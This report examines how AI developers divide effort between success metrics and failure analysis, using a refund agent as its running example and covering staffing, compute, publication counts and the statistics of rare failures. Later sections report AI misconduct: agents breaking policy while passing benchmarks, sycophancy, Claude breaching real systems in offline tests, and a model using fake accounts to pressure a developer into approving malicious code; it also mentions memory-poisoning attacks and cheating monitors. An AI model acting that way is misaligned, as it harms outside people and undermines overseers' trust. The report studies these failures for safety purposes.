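# How AI development teams divide effort between success metrics and anticipating failure

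## Success metrics, failure modes and the people who decide between them

Teams that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems divide limited staff, computing power and time between improving their success metrics and working out how their systems could fail. Success metrics include accuracy on a standard test and the share of users who return. The choice arises at frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and in product teams, which build applications, often on another company's model.

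Suppose a product team at an online shop is building a refund agent and has a week left before launch. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps toward a goal. The refund agent talks with customers, looks up their orders, applies the shop's refund rules and issues payments. In tests it completes 80% of requests. The team could spend the week raising that to 85% by rewriting the agent's instructions and fixing the kinds of request it most often fails to complete. Or it could look for ways the agent might pay out wrongly, such as refunding someone posing as the customer, refunding an order twice or exceeding the shop's limit. Some of this work serves both goals, but the team can't do all of it in a week.

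The completion rate is a success metric, a number a team uses to judge how well its system is doing. Paying an impostor is a failure mode, a way the system can go wrong. Engineers used the idea long before AI. ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide from a quality management society, traces "failure mode and effects analysis" to the U.S. military in the 1940s and includes potential failures as well as actual ones. Failure analysis, in the broad sense, is any work that finds, ranks and prevents failure modes, before or after release.

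Success metrics and failure modes sometimes overlap. If the refund team starts counting wrongful payouts and holds itself to a target, that count also becomes a success metric. The team's metrics still don't cover failure modes that nobody has thought to count.

### Completing the task and breaking the rules

A completion rate depends on what the test checks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer and the agent works under a written policy. The grader compares the final state of the company's database with the state it should have reached. This comparison misses an invented refund rule if the agent still leaves the database in the correct state.

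Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a result a corrupt success. They ran three models from 2025 on the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. They had GPT-5 check each run against six conditions, among them whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, whether its statements about the policy were true, and whether it had done what it claimed. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes broke at least one condition. When only runs that met all six conditions counted, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model it had beaten on the original score.

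GPT-5 was one of the three models, so it partly graded its own work, though a manual review of all 131 airline cases upheld more than nine in ten of its verdicts. A bigger limitation is that the method treats a misstated rule and a forbidden refund as equally bad, so the percentages measure how often agents broke rules but give little indication of how much damage they did.

People disagree about how closely a test should check an agent's steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, advises teams to grade the result more than the steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. It cites a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written but got the customer a better outcome by using a loophole in the policy, though the airline might have objected. Yet the guide's sample test for a refund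 agent prescribes some steps: the agent must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 or less and send a confirmation. This seems sensible, because the order in which an agent looks things up rarely matters, but skipping the identity check is a fault even when the right person gets the money.

### Products that do not work and products that do harm

A reliability failure means the product does not work; for example, the refund agent times out, loses track of the order or leaves the request unresolved. A harm affects users or third parties, as when the agent discloses a customer's address to a stranger. Engineers at Salesforce give the example of an agent that refunds the correct invoice but also alters another customer's record. The two categories overlap. If the agent rejects a valid claim, the product has failed and the customer loses money.

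Teams put different amounts of effort into different kinds of failure. A team trying to raise its completion rate will fix many reliability failures along the way, because they lower the rate. Harm to someone outside the conversation may not affect the rate, so someone has to look for it deliberately.

Safety work is the part of failure analysis that deals with harm to people or loss of control over the system, but sources define its scope differently. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) separates security failures, such as an attacker changing the agent's goal, from safety failures, which often harm users or society at large. *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both in "robustness". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats safety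 as one part of reliability that covers only how much damage an agent does in ordinary operation and excludes deliberate attacks. Counts of safety staff or safety papers therefore mean little unless the reader knows what was counted as safety.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability that it violates a constraint and the average severity of its violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 tasks out of 100 therefore scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 out of 100. Few teams would consider the two equivalent. For this kind of reason, Rabanser and colleagues also report probability and severity separately, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability average, where good ordinary behaviour could hide a rare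 catastrophe.

### The stages of development

Development runs roughly from choosing a problem to monitoring the finished product, although the 18 engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) described something closer to a continual loop.

When a team chooses the problem, the usual metric is a forecast of how many refund requests the agent could take over each month, and at what cost. Failure analysis at this point could mean asking which refunds an agent should never decide alone. Microsoft recommends that engineers go through its list of failure modes while they are still designing the agent. *Appendix A* of the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, likewise allows for test planning as early as the design phase.

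The team then sets the objective. For the refund agent, this may be the correct final state of the database. Setting the objective is harder for a frontier lab that uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well, because the lab must decide what earns a good score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) includes correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the considerations, and says their relative weights shape the model's eventual behaviour. The team can anticipate failures by asking what behaviour would score well and still be wrong. If it tests its refund agent only on valid claims, it may end up with an agent that approves every claim. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search, and had to test queries where the model should not search as well as those where it should.

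During data collection and training, a lab changes the model itself. A product team that rents a model mostly writes instructions and connects tools, though it may also train the model further on its own examples. Both can track accuracy on examples held back from training and check which customers and kinds of claim are missing from the data. Shankar and colleagues found that engineers put a lot of effort into test sets that covered the subgroups they cared about.

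Offline evaluation tests a system on fixed tasks before real users see it, and the team has to decide which pass rate to use. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and for a refund agent the second figure is closer to what customers will experience. For failure analysis, the team reads the transcripts, including those of runs that passed. OpenAI also has experienced staff converse with each new model, and runs separate safety evaluations. As of May 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress, but committed to making such behaviour a reason to block a launch as well.

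Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, is almost entirely failure analysis. Teams can measure the share of attacks that succeed, but that share depends heavily on the attackers' skill. Testers of the refund agent might pose as another customer or plant a false instruction in the agent's memory, an attack that Microsoft considers particularly insidious.

An A/B test gives different users different versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Customers rarely complain about getting money they weren't owed, so the refund team would also need to audit a sample of payments in each group. The team may not have time, because Anthropic says it takes days or weeks to get a statistically significant result.

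The release review determines whether the system may go to users, and on what conditions. It mostly gathers metrics from earlier stages, but it also adds a judgement of the remaining risk to the failure analysis. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes one such process, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises leadership on whether to deploy it. One possible condition is a staged release, in which a few users get the system first and access widens as evidence accumulates.

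After launch, the team monitors live completion rates, costs and complaints, and it can trace individual failures back to their source. The engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues patched known failure modes with simple rules and added failures from live use to their test sets. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures a good start for a test set. The drawback is that the problem has already reached users by the time the team hears of it.

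### Who decides

Researchers choose training methods and help define what the training rewards. Engineers build the system and usually write many of its tests. Product managers set the targets and often the launch date, while safety staff search for harms and organise red teaming. Executives control budgets and make the final decision on at least the large launches.

In a small product team, one person may hold several of these roles. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* and found that 70.4% relied on developers to test as a side task and 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria. NIST's *Audience* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it. Anthropic settled on having dedicated teams own the testing infrastructure, while product teams and subject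 experts write most of the tasks and run the evaluations.

Frontier labs have more formal procedures for the most serious risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees its decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) specified that the committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, and OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic (2023) has a comparable document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An April 2026 revision allows Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board, to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

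Little of this work covers the shop's refunds. A lab can test whether its model helps with cyberattacks, but it does not know the shop's payment limit or how the shop identifies customers. The product team knows both but has limited knowledge of the model it rents. NIST warns that third-party technology may be opaque and that the supplier's risk tolerance may differ from the buyer's. A model's score can also vary between products. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same set of business tasks inside two coding products, and it scored 64.41 out of 100 in one and 53.45 in the other. The product team therefore has to look for wrongful refunds itself, whatever tests the lab has already run.

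### What effort consists of

Staff is the most visible part of effort. In the refund team's final week, its three engineers have 15 working days between them, and each day one of them spends impersonating customers leaves one fewer for work on dropped requests. Skills also matter, because the person best at tuning instructions may be poor at thinking like a fraudster.

The second component is compute, the processing power used for training and testing. In the retail tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 used about 71,000 tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers commonly charge) on an average task. At that rate, running 200 test conversations four times each would take about 57 million tokens, not counting those a second model would use to grade them. At a frontier lab, evaluations compete with training for the same machines.

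Calendar time is separate from working time because some evidence can't be collected faster by adding staff. An A/B test on a small shop's customers, for example, has to run until enough of them have taken part, however many engineers are on the team.

The last component is the authority to stop a release. An engineer who discovers on the fourth day that the agent pays impostors can report the fault and try to fix it, but the launch goes ahead unless someone with authority over the date postpones it. Counting staff and compute doesn't capture that authority, and two teams with identical budgets can differ entirely in who holds it.

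## How much effort goes to each: staff, compute and publications

Frontier labs don't publish a standard account of how they split their effort, so outsiders estimate it from job titles, recruitment pages, financial filings and research output. Nearly all of these estimates are about safety work, because labs have teams and job titles for it. Hardly anyone counts the hours engineers spend on other failure analysis, such as checking whether an agent pays the same refund twice.

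### Staff

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made "a rough estimate" of the share of employees at the leading labs who work on safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's unsigned summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

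Mentat points out that the count has no published method or definition of a safety role, which could mean alignment research (making models pursue the goals their developents intend), red teaming, policy or policing abuse. The labs also vary widely around the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If the total includes those numbers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 people between them.

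A second count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, gives very different numbers, with 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of 604 worldwide. It covers people who work full time on technical research, and its figures for large labs are partly inferred from what those labs publish. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between the two counts. OpenAI's safety staff may have grown between them, but growth from 15 to 200 in about a year seems unlikely.

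For xAI, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides some corroboration, reporting no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. xAI received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. However, the grades are a poor guide to resources, because the 37 indicators behind them cover matters such as testing, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection, and none measures the share of staff or compute devoted to safety.

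Any staff share also goes out of date quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, nearly half of Olson's total for all four labs six months earlier. Mentat adds that OpenAI was reportedly planning to almost double its workforce during the year. If a lab grows from 4,000 people to 8,000 while its safety team grows from 200 to 300, the safety share falls from 5% to 3.75%, although 100 more people are looking for failures. The team's size is a better guide than its share to how much it can check, though the share better reflects the lab's priorities.

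Job advertisements show where labs want to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles open at leading labs in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

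Denain and Hutcheson report no separate figure for safety. If safety researchers are counted as research staff, their share of openings can't exceed those last two percentages, though safety engineers and policy staff may be counted in other categories. Openings are also a weak guide to hiring, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

Part of the growth in sales openings came from technical staff who help customers deploy the models. Their share of openings rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. An engineer who installs an agent in a customer's business will see it fail in ways the lab did not predict, and may spend much of the week finding out why. That work is failure analysis by this report's definition, but it is counted as sales when openings are sorted by job title.

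Some sources do pick out safety openings. The job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has listed 39 roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, but the board is selective and groups safety with policy and security. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that labs were trying to strengthen their safety teams, and cited an OpenAI post for a specialist in biological and chemical risks with a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. The salary suggests OpenAI badly wants the specialist, but one advertisement doesn't show how big the team is. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which may provide better data if someone classifies the safety roles month by month.

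Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of labour, because two researchers with the same job title may now direct very different amounts of machine work. According to an October 2026 finding on the same Epoch AI page, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

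### Compute

Epoch AI estimated that compute made up 54% to 62% of costs at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, while staff made up less than 25%. It could not isolate staff costs at Anthropic. Epoch AI divided costs into compute for research and development, other compute, staff and everything else, without separating out safety spending in any category.

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. In 2023, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team,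 that its compute had never come close to the promised 20%.

Even if OpenAI had fully delivered on the pledge, the team's share of its computing capacity would have shrunk as the company grew, because the pledge was based on what OpenAI had secured in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 figure. The comparison is rough because OpenAI made the pledge in the middle of 2023 and "secured" may include chips it had ordered but not yet received. The wording also doesn't make clear whether the team would have a fifth of those chips throughout the four years or a fixed amount of computing spread over them.

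Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed in October as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used the financial statements in the filing to calculate that at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The table compares the remainder, which went to other uses, with outside estimates that Gan collected.

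| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | research and development | outside estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | research and development | outside estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | research and development | outside estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | everything except paying customers | company accounts |
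| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | everything except paying customers | company accounts |

None of these figures separates out safety research. Anthropic's remainder combines research, model development, the company's own use of its models and service to free users. Safety research could be 1% or 20% of the total, and either would be consistent with the accounts. Anthropic, quoted by Gan, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among these uses, so an investor can't infer the split from which data centre or contract the chips belong to.

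The sums in that remainder are large. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. One percent of that quarterly figure is nearly $100 million, almost 25% of the 2023 total. A lab whose compute spending grows this fast can sharply cut the share it gives to safety and still run many more safety experiments than before.

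Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Rijo reports that in the third quarter the company bought $5.0 billion of compute on a short-term basis, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Under those conditions, a large safety experiment means either taking chips from other work or paying for expensive new ones.

Anthropic wrote the filing for investors, and its omission of safety spending is not evidence that the spending is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. That duty alone does not show how many chips go toward that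 purpose.

Looking at individual training runs wouldn't show how much compute goes to safety either. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Those experiments presumably include many safety experiments, alongside thousands of small tests of ways to make models more capable.

### Publications

Published research is easier to count because anyone can read it. In an informal count of publications up to 2025, a language model classified titles by whether they concerned safety. The titles came from 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. The share about safety fell over the years at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The companies' shares were close enough that their uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

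This result conflicts with Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-minded of the three, but it is weak evidence. The count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries a lot of its safety research, including work on detecting lies. Anthropic's main pages also carry more product news than they used to, which lowers the safety share even if the amount of safety research stays the same. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share relative to companies that do little such work.

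A bigger problem is that labs rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but have less reason to withhold much of their safety research. Suppose a lab runs 10 safety projects and 90 projects to make its models more capable, and publishes eight of each. A reader of its website would conclude that half of its research was about safety, when the true figure is 10%. If the reader also missed a blog containing four of the safety papers, the apparent share would drop to a third. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, but nobody outside the lab knows how large either one is, so outsiders can't correct for them.

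Counting each publication as one unit adds another distortion, because a post about a week's experiment counts the same as a paper that took ten people a year. Weighting papers by their number of authors would help a little, but it would still leave out the unpublished projects.

A publication count is still useful for a narrower purpose, measuring how much safety research a lab shares with others. That matters to outside researchers who want to check or build on the work, though the number of useful papers matters more to them than the percentage of the lab's papers that are about safety.

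### Product teams

Evidence on product teams is thinner still. The closest figures come from the survey by Lu and colleagues, in which most companies left testing to developers as a side task. Its 27 companies are too few to represent the thousands that build on rented models, but the finding shows why a headcount would miss some of this work. A company with no safety or testing staff may still have engineers who spend a day a week trying to break their own product.

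A survey of what share of companies monitor their AI systems after launch would not show whether they analyze failures, because a company could count tracking success metrics as monitoring. A shop could truthfully say that it monitors its refund agent if it tracked completion rate, response time and running costs but never checked whether the right people received the money. The survey would also need questions about which failure modes the company looks for, how many cases someone reads and what happens when that person finds a fault.

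### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different people. A hypothetical lab of 1,000 people might have a safety team of 35, or 3.5% of staff. If another 300 engineers each spend a tenth of their time looking for harmful behaviour in what they build, they add the equivalent of 30 full-time staff, which raises the share to 6.5%. Including 60 people in security, policy and abuse prevention raises it to 12.5%. A critic and a press officer could therefore accurately cite different figures for the same lab.

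The same difficulty affects targets. Gan cites a 2024 appeal by Bengio and colleagues for AI companies to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The roughly tenfold gap between that target and Olson's 3.4% does not measure the shortfall, because the target is a share of research and development spending and Olson's figure is a share of all employees, including sales staff and lawyers. Gan's own model of compute allocation starts from a safety share of 5%, which is assumed from a scenario rather than measured.

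Some work serves both purposes. If a lab trains a model to follow its operator's written rules more closely, a refund agent built on that model will pay fewer impostors and complete more tasks, so both the safety team and the product team could claim the project. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, and that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder than detecting how much compute a lab uses.

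One could classify such a project by its purpose or its effect. Purpose is easy to record at the start, but it depends on what the people requesting the budget say. Effect is closer to what an outsider cares about, but it may take a year to emerge, and a technique can end up helping mostly with the goal its inventors didn't have in mind. Neither rule is clearly right, and two labs that choose differently will report different shares of effort for identical work.

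Compute used for testing is hard to divide between measuring success and anticipating failure because the same tests can serve both. The refund team's test conversations, for example, use about 57 million tokens. The team calculates its completion rate from the transcripts, then rereads them for wrongful payouts. It could count all, half or none of the tokens as failure analysis. The argument for none is that the team would have run the tests anyway and the second reading took only staff time. Accountants face the same question when one process yields two products, and they settle it by adopting a rule and applying it consistently, but AI developers have no shared rule.

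Outside monitoring of chips can't show which compute is used for safety testing. Gan cites research showing that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But much safety testing consists of running a finished model on difficult prompts, which may look to the provider much like running the model for ordinary users.

### What a usable disclosure would contain

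A lab that wanted to report useful figures would first publish its definition of safety work, with examples of projects that count and projects that don't. It would then report how much time staff across the company spend on that work, including engineers outside its safety teams, along with the total number of employees on the same date. A narrow figure for dedicated safety staff and a broader one for all failure analysis would be more useful than a single number, because readers could compare each with the matching figure from another lab.

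A lab should report its compute in at least three categories: work done only for safety, work that serves both safety and capability, and all other research and development. With a separate category for mixed work, the lab wouldn't have to split that work arbitrarily, and readers could see how much the safety total depends on where it is counted. The lab should give the amounts in chip-hours as well as dollars. If it rented expensive short-term chips for safety experiments one quarter, its safety spending would rise even though its researchers ran no more experiments. The lab should also count the compute used by coding agents under the projects they work on, since these agents now do some of the work that staff figures used to include.

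For a pledge such as OpenAI's, readers need the amount promised in chip-hours, the date of the baseline and a yearly statement of what the team received. A lab that changes its definitions should also recalculate its figures for earlier years, because otherwise an apparent rise may only reflect relabelling.

Once outsiders judge a lab by the share of its effort that goes to safety, that share becomes another success metric, and the lab would be tempted to raise it the easiest way, by relabelling other projects as safety work. An independent reviewer could guard against this by classifying a random sample of projects without seeing the lab's labels, then publishing how often the reviewer's labels differ from the lab's.

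Labs can fairly object that a detailed breakdown would help competitors. Publishing ranges, or publishing figures six months late, would address much of that objection. Anthropic has already published accounts from which Gan could work out a limit on its spending for customers. A future edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey could also ask labs for hours and compute under common definitions. The survey already includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai all returned it for the 2026 index.

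A product team can give a simpler account. The shop's refund team could fit its own on half a page, listing the days it spent raising the completion rate, the days it spent trying to get the agent to make incorrect payments, the number of transcripts someone read, the number of payments it audited after launch, and the name of the person who could have postponed the launch.

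## Why failure is harder to measure than success

A team that spends three days working on a refund agent's completion rate can usually tell whether the rate has changed. If the team spends three days trying to make the agent pay the wrong people and finds no wrongful payments, it can't tell whether the agent is sound or the tests were too few. Finding no failures is weaker evidence that the agent is sound when the failure is rare, because a small number of tests is more likely to miss it.

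### Averages and rare events

Suppose the team wants to know whether new instructions have really raised the completion rate from 80% to 85%. Luck affects any sample, so the team needs enough test conversations to tell a real gain from a lucky run. The number needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 80% and 85%, the formula gives about 900 conversations per version.

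Now suppose the team wants to show that the agent pays an impostor less than once in 10,000 conversations. If each conversation independently has a probability p of this failure, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the team can rule out a rate of p once that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the rule requires about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

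| True failure rate | Failure-free trials needed to rule it out | Chance that a 1,000-case test misses it | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | under 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 99% | 10 |

A test of 1,000 cases would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases. A service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

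Testing 30,000 conversations is enough only if the team sees no failures. If it sees one, it needs about 47,000 conversations to support the same claim. An agent that fails on average once in 30,000 conversations, a third of the rate the team allows, would still fail at least once in 63% of 30,000-conversation tests. Checking whether a fix worked takes far more conversations. By the first formula, detecting a drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about 470,000 conversations per version.

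Small tests are still useful for common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight public test suites and found that seven had enough prompts to catch a 1% failure rate at least 95% of the time. None could do that for a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that failure rate would produce no harmful output on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. A model that produces none on AdvBench probably fails on fewer than 1 in 174 such requests, and Kaur recommends that labs publish that limit instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output.

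Zero failures in 20 attempts is compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%, but labs don't always publish enough for a reader to calculate this upper limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a failure rate reported as 0%, without the number of attempts or the rounding rule, doesn't even establish that no failures occurred.

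The formulas also assume that test cases are independent, but teams often write them by rewording a smaller set of templates. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 30,000 conversations come from 1,200 templates with 25 variants each, and the correlation is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 8,800 independent ones. The team could then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,900, rather than 1 in 10,000.

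Running each prompt only once causes another error, because a model may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority result over 20 runs, and the two disagreed on about 7.5% of prompts.

A team needs to review far fewer conversations to search for any failure than to rule out a particular one, provided that whoever reads the transcripts can recognise a fault. If an agent has 50 separate failure modes, each occurring once in 10,000 conversations, something goes wrong about once in 200. About 600 conversations would then give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

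### What the search costs

GPT-5 used 71,000 tokens on an average retail task. At that rate, comparing two versions on 900 conversations each takes about 128 million tokens, and running 30,000 conversations takes about 2.1 billion. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the first test costs about $260 and the second about $4,300. Many companies could afford the larger test before a major launch, but they might not want to repeat it after every change to the agent's instructions.

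Reading the transcripts can cost more than producing them. If the team scripted the impostor, a simple program can check whether money moved, but someone has to read the transcripts to find faults the team did not script. At three minutes each, 30,000 transcripts would take one person 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

Teams therefore use another model as a grader, which also makes mistakes. With a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the 30,000 transcripts contain about three failures. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of the transcripts without failures would produce about 300 false alarms, making the real failures hard to find. If it also misses one real failure in five, the team needs 37,500 transcripts with no detected failures to support the claim that 30,000 would have supported if the grader caught every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests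 frontier models, had this problem when it built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests. The institute refined the monitor several times and checked it against examples that people had found by hand, but still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

A frontier lab can search for failures on a scale few product teams could pay for, but it can still miss some at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. The larger search found the same four incidents and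 no others as serious.

### Errors over many steps

If an agent must get 20 steps right to complete a task, and each step succeeds 98% of the time independently of the others, it completes the task about 67% of the time (0.98^20). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need about 99.95% reliability per step, or one error in 2,000 steps. By the rule of three, a team would have to observe about 6,000 steps without an error to confirm that reliability with 95% confidence.

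Real steps are rarely independent, partly because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose nine tasks in ten never go wrong, and in the tenth each step succeeds only 80% of the time. The average step still succeeds 98% of the time, but the agent now completes about 90% of its tasks. The refund team would gain more from finding out what the hard tasks have in common than from improving every step a little.

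Agents can also correct themselves. If the refund agent notices and repairs half its errors, a step that is 98% reliable becomes effectively 99% reliable, and the completion rate rises to about 82%. Errors can also cause further errors. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record at step 3 may then take five more wrong steps. Counting faulty steps would give six errors with one cause, which makes tasks look more likely to fail than they are and understates how much damage each failure does.

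The team can avoid the multiplication by testing whole tasks, provided the test tasks are as long as the real ones. OpenAI reached a similar view after incidents with a long-running model led it to pause internal use. It wrote new tests based on the failures it had observed, and found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model behave more safely in use. Its safety team also had to consider where a sequence of actions was heading, since each action may look acceptable on its own.

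### Failures nobody has imagined

The refund agent exists to settle refund requests, so its success metric, completion rate, follows almost directly from its purpose. But a team can test for a failure only after someone thinks of the case that might cause it, such as a customer who asks for a refund in one currency and payment in another. Structured hazard methods can help teams find more of these cases, but they also depend on what the people using them can foresee. OpenAI's offline results for a 2025 update to GPT-4o looked good, but none of its launch tests tracked whether the model had become too flattering.

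Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that internal red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for failures they can imagine from their own position. They cite a voice assistant that in 2021 told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. An engineer would recognise the danger at once, and so might never think to ask whether a child would follow the instruction. They recommend independent outside testing and continued monitoring after release. Outside testers would bring different experience, but they too can only write tests for failures they have thought of.

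Tests of success sometimes reveal these failures by accident. In 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking capability by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

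The failure occurred in a fifth of runs, so researchers could find it with fewer than 30,000 trials, provided they gave the model an opportunity to fail this way and checked more than whether it had retrieved the data. For failures this common, a team with limited time may learn more by varying the test conditions and reading transcripts closely than by running the same test many more times.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

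In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, described a problem they called underspecification. They trained several copies of the same model on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost equally on ordinary tests but diverged on harder ones. The performance of models that read eye images, for instance, varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The data and the test did not contain enough information to determine which of many equally accurate models would work best elsewhere.

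The refund team could face the same problem. Two versions of its agent might both complete 85% of test requests, one by checking the customer's identity against the order and the other by accepting whatever name the customer gives. If every test customer is honest, adding more test conversations won't reveal the difference.

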